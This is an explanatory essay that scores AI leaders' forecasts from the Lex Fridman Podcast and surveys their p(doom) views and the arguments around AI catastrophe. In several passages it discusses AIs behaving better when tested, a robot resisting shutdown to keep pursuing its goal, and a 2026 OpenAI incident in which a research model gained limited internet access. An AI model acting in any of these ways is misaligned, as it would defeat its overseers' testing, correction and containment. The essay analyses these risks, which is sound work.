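|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2024: 90% on SWE-bench | November 2025 | About 77% at the deadline, and over 90% in April 2026 | Late |
| Amodei, November 2024: clusters costing a few billion dollars | End of 2025 | $7 billion by March 2025 | Right |
| Musk, April 2019: hands on the wheel for at least six months | Not before October 2019 | Drivers still had to supervise | Right |
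| Musk, April 2019: human intervention makes Teslas less safe | End of 2020 | Drivers were still preventing accidents in December 2021 | Wrong |
| Musk, December 2021: level four driving | End of 2022 | A few cars in one city in January 2026 | Late, at best |
| LeCun, January 2022: text-trained models never learn the table example | Never | Models had learned it by 2023 | Wrong |

Of the four forecasts that something would happen by a given date, one was right, two came true late and one was wrong. Of the two forecasts that something would not happen, one was right and one was wrong. Amodei's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are still open.

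Nobody gave a probability, but their wording suggests roughly how confident they were. Suppose "probably" means 70%, "quite likely" 75%, "I'd be shocked if it's not" 95% and "never" 100%. The Brier scores for the four misses, where lower is better, are 0.49 for Amodei on SWE-bench, 0.56 for Musk on level four driving, 0.90 for Musk on human intervention and 1.00 for LeCun. All four are worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The exact scores depend on the percentage given to each phrase, but with any sensible percentages the two most confident statements score worst.

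Six forecasts from three people are too few for a success rate to mean much, especially as half are about the same company's cars. The direction of the misses is more informative. Musk and Amodei expected their own companies' technology to improve faster than it did, and LeCun expected a method he doubted to achieve less than it did. The only "by" forecast that clearly came true was about spending, which is the easiest of these things for a company head to predict because he and his competitors set it.

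## What did guests say about the chance of catastrophe?

Guests gave Fridman dates for AGI fairly readily, but they rarely put a number on the chance that it would end in catastrophe. Six of them answered questions about the danger between March 2024 and July 2025:

| Guest | What Fridman asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, March 2024 | Why are "AI doomers" wrong? | Their scenarios rely on assumptions that are mostly false |
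| Sam Altman, March 2024 | Are you afraid of losing control of AGI itself? | Not his top worry at the time |
| Roman Yampolskiy, June 2024 | How likely is superintelligent AI to destroy human civilization in the next hundred years? | Controlling it forever is impossible |
| Dario Amodei, November 2024 | How does Anthropic's safety policy work? | It addresses two grave dangers, misuse and AI acting on its own, and both look solvable |
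| Sundar Pichai, June 2025 | How likely are AGI and its successors to destroy civilization? | The underlying risk is "pretty high", but he is optimistic |
| Demis Hassabis, July 2025 | How likely is civilization to destroy itself? | "Definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" |

None of these answers includes a percentage. Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wouldn't give one because it would imply a precision that doesn't exist, and that he didn't know how other people arrived at theirs. He did give AGI a 50% chance by 2030, but for that forecast he could draw on decades of watching AI improve, whereas nobody has seen a civilization try to control a superintelligence. He called the risk "non-negligible", which could mean 1% or 30%, and said that research into the risks probably needed ten times as much effort.

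### Numbers that came from someone else

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman introduces Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, as someone who puts the chance that AGI will kill everyone at 99.99%, with "many more nines". When Fridman asked him for the probability, Yampolskiy replied, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman suggested a hundred years, and Yampolskiy began his argument without giving a figure. Fridman supplied both the number and the time limit, at separate points, though the 99.99% may well be Yampolskiy's real view.

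A 2026 forum post attributes a p(doom) of about 10% to Pichai. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman gave that figure as his own estimate, so the attribution is wrong unless Pichai gave the same number elsewhere.

Outside the podcast, Musk and Amodei have both put numbers on the chance of catastrophe, though neither gave a timeframe. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20%. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction.

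Eliezer Yudkowsky is the guest people most associate with predictions of doom. Confirming whether he gave a percentage in his 2023 episode would require checking the recording. His main claim was that everyone dies if people build a superintelligent AI and fail to control it.

### What the number would measure

Yampolskiy was right to ask about the time frame. If the risk were the same every year, 99.99% over a century would mean about 9% a year. Fridman's 10% would mean about 0.1% a year if he meant over a century, or about 1% a year if he meant over the next decade.

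Fridman's question to Hassabis was also broader than the one he had asked Pichai a month earlier. It covered any way civilization could destroy itself, including nuclear war without AI, so the probability should be at least as high. Hassabis answered as if Fridman had asked about AI, so the broader wording probably had little effect on his answer.

The wording of a question does affect experts' estimates, however. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group estimated the chance of this happening specifically because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

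Fridman suggested to Pichai that people should also consider p(doom) without AI, since AI might help prevent wars and other disasters. Pichai agreed, and Hassabis said a month later that he would be really worried for humanity if nothing like AI were coming. The comparison is sensible, but if AI carries a 10% chance of ending civilization, building it can reduce the total danger only if all the other dangers together exceed 10%, even assuming AI would eliminate every one of them. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis estimated those other dangers.

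### One chance to get it right

Summify's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-made summary of his episode, includes the line "we only get one try". Yudkowsky gives the full argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 blog post linked from the podcast's page for the episode. He argues that developers can safely test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. At some point they must rely on those methods to control an AI strong enough to do so, and it may behave differently from anything they have tested. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

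Yampolskiy made a similar case by comparing AI with ordinary computer security. He argued that someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and credit card, but humanity could not replace its civilization. He said Fridman was really asking whether people could create the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years or more.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the strongest reply in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks they can learn a lot before it, because weaker AIs will fail in smaller ways that researchers can study. Fridman made a similar point to Yampolskiy, saying he couldn't see AI going from helping people write emails to destroying civilization without any warning in between.

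Yampolskiy gave several reasons why the warnings might not help:

- Companies find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. An AI could pass human level two months into a nine-month training run and be dangerous before anyone tests it.
- Tests can reveal bad behavior, but they can't rule it out, because an AI may behave well when it knows that people are testing it.
- Small accidents may work like vaccines. People see that 12 died and everyone else is fine, so they carry on.

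The long-run chance of catastrophe depends mainly on whether the annual risk falls as people learn. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year. If it never falls, the chance of catastrophe is 63% within a century and approaches certainty after that. If it halves every ten years, the chance over all future time is only about 14%. A small risk that never shrinks would be enough for Yampolskiy's argument. His demand for software with no bugs is unnecessary, and it goes too far because most bugs wouldn't kill anyone.

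### Jet engines and AI police

LeCun expects the risk to shrink because he thinks AGI will develop gradually rather than in a single event. He said that developers would first build AI about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve it, adding guardrails and correcting them when they failed. He compared this to jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without discovering any general principle of engine safety.

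Even if LeCun is right about the AI he wants to build, his reassurance doesn't cover the AI that people are using now. He himself agreed with the "doomers" that language models are not controllable, and the leading AI systems of December 2026 are still language models. The guardrails he had in mind belong to a different design, "objective-driven AI", which would choose its answers by optimizing a goal while following built-in rules such as obeying humans.

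The comparison with engines is also weaker than it sounds. Engineers design each part of an engine for a purpose, whereas Yampolskiy compared training a model to watering a plant and then finding out what has grown. Unlike an engine, a model may detect a test and behave better during it.

LeCun was also optimistic because he thought intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He said this desire is hardwired into social species such as humans and baboons, but that orangutans lack it even though they are almost as smart as people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Fridman's first guests, had answered this argument in an online debate with LeCun in 2019. Russell argued that even without an urge to dominate, a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun responded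 that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, which brings the disagreement back to whether the safeguards would work.

LeCun said that if an AI did go rogue, "my smart AI police" would deal with it. He thought no single AI would get far ahead of the others because breakthroughs spread so quickly. Others had reproduced AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, within three months. But dangerous abilities would spread just as quickly as defensive ones. Yampolskiy said that defenders have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one gap. Hassabis also hopes to use AI to detect threats early, but said this would help only if that AI was reliable. If companies train the defensive AI and the rogue AI by similar methods, both may have the same flaw.

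### Would fear unite people?

Pichai was optimistic mainly because of how he expected people to respond to the risk. He said an organization can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works toward the same goal, but that it is very hard to organize all of humanity that way. He thought a high p(doom) would give everyone the same goal, and that their efforts would then reduce the risk. He called this effect "self-modulating".

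People react to the danger they perceive, which may be much smaller than the real one. Amodei described this problem on the Lex Fridman Podcast, comparing the risks to ghosts because they don't exist yet but are approaching very fast. Anyone who raises the alarm too early looks foolish, which makes the next warning easier to ignore. He also said that it may not matter if three out of five companies are safe when the other two are not, so even broad agreement might not be enough.

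Pichai's argument also becomes weaker as more people believe it, because people who are confident that humanity will rise to the challenge have less reason to act themselves.

### The "theatrical" risk

Altman had nearly the opposite worry, that people would fear the wrong danger. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that an AI escaping its box was a "theatrical risk", one that would make a good film climax and so gets more attention than slower harms. He noted that air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear reactors, but most people would worry more about living next to a reactor than a coal plant. He still took the possibility of escape seriously, saying that the problem was very hard, that OpenAI had people working on it, and that it might become his top worry again.

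OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Containment had failed at Altman's own company, which took the failure seriously enough to stop some of its most valuable work for 11 days, so it is hard to dismiss the danger as a film plot. But limited internet access is far from taking over the world, and the incident alone doesn't show that the model aimed to escape or could have kept running outside OpenAI's computers. The incident also doesn't refute Altman's point about public attention.

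The incident is also weak evidence about who is right on the larger question, because LeCun and Yampolskiy both expected such incidents. LeCun had said that guardrails would sometimes fail and that developers would then fix them. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Yampolskiy had said that accidents would not stop the research, and OpenAI resumed work in less than two weeks. Even Pichai could claim some support, because alarm led to action, although only one company had to agree.

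Amodei's remarks have held up best. In 2024 he said that Anthropic didn't expose its model to the internet during training, because a model that is still changing could affect the real world. OpenAI's new rule requires the same precaution almost two years later. Amodei also warned that ordinary sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies run AI, would not be enough to contain much more capable models. He thought it far better to build a model that doesn't need containing.

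### Why nobody can score p(doom)

Forecasts that AI will kill everyone can be checked only if people survive, so the recorded outcome will always be 0. The Brier score, where lower is better, is then the square of the forecast. Fridman's 10% would score 0.01 and a forecast of 99.99% would score 0.9998. The lowest forecast would always score best, even if humanity had survived by luck. A catastrophe that left survivors would avoid this problem, but guests seldom say whether their forecasts include this kind of event.

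Some narrower claims are easier to check. Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels. A level 2 model gives no meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction beyond what a search engine provides, while a level 3 model could make terrorists or other non-state groups more dangerous. In November 2024, Amodei said that he "would not be surprised at all" if a model reached level 3 in 2025, and that he would be very surprised if it took until 2030.

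In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. That fits what Amodei said, but he gets little credit for it. He said only that he wouldn't be surprised, so he couldn't have been proved wrong, and his own company decides when to apply the protections.

LeCun said in March 2024 that studies increasingly suggested language models were no more help in making a biological weapon than a search engine and a library. Amodei said much the same about that year's models. The release of Opus 4 suggests this was becoming less certain by 2025. Researchers can test the claim directly by giving people the same harmless laboratory task with and without AI, so the claim is more useful for judging forecasters than any p(doom).

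### Who was worried, and who changed

The heads of AI companies mostly said that the danger was real, that they could manage it, and that they should keep building. This position is convenient for them, but they may also sincerely believe it. Yampolskiy drew the opposite conclusion from the danger, that "the only way to win this game is not to play it".

LeCun and Max Tegmark are both professors, but they disagree sharply about the risk. Fridman's impression was that engineers building the most advanced AI put p(doom) between 1% and 20%. Both medians from the survey by Grace and colleagues also fall in that range.

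LeCun is less of an outlier than his reputation suggests. In a post that Fridman read to Yampolskiy, LeCun said that he did acknowledge risks and thought open research was the best way to reduce them. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a LessWrong forum post, instead describes him as the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" not to acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. LeCun worried most that a few companies would control everyone's information through closed AI systems, and Amodei was also very worried about concentrated power. LeCun differs most from the others in his remedy, which is to let anyone download and modify powerful models. Yampolskiy compared that to giving weapons to psychopaths, and Hassabis said he had not heard a clear way to keep such models from bad actors while letting everyone else build on them.

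Few guests clearly changed their minds about the risk. Altman told Fridman in March 2023 that there was "some chance" Yudkowsky was right, and a year later that loss of control wasn't his top worry, but the two statements are compatible. Tegmark changed his proposed solution more than his view of the problem. In early 2021, he told Fridman that automation had so far done harm because people trusted systems they didn't understand, not because machines had turned evil. His examples were the Boeing 737 Max and a trading program that lost $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. He wanted to make AI easier to understand. By April 2023, his institute was calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and his next episode with Fridman was titled *The Case for Halting AI Development*.

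The risk of catastrophe became a more respectable subject. Introducing Tegmark in 2021, Fridman complained that most AI researchers gave little thought to existential risk because they saw their algorithms as "useful but dumb". Four years later, Pichai told him that p(doom) occasionally came up in conversations in Google's office kitchens.
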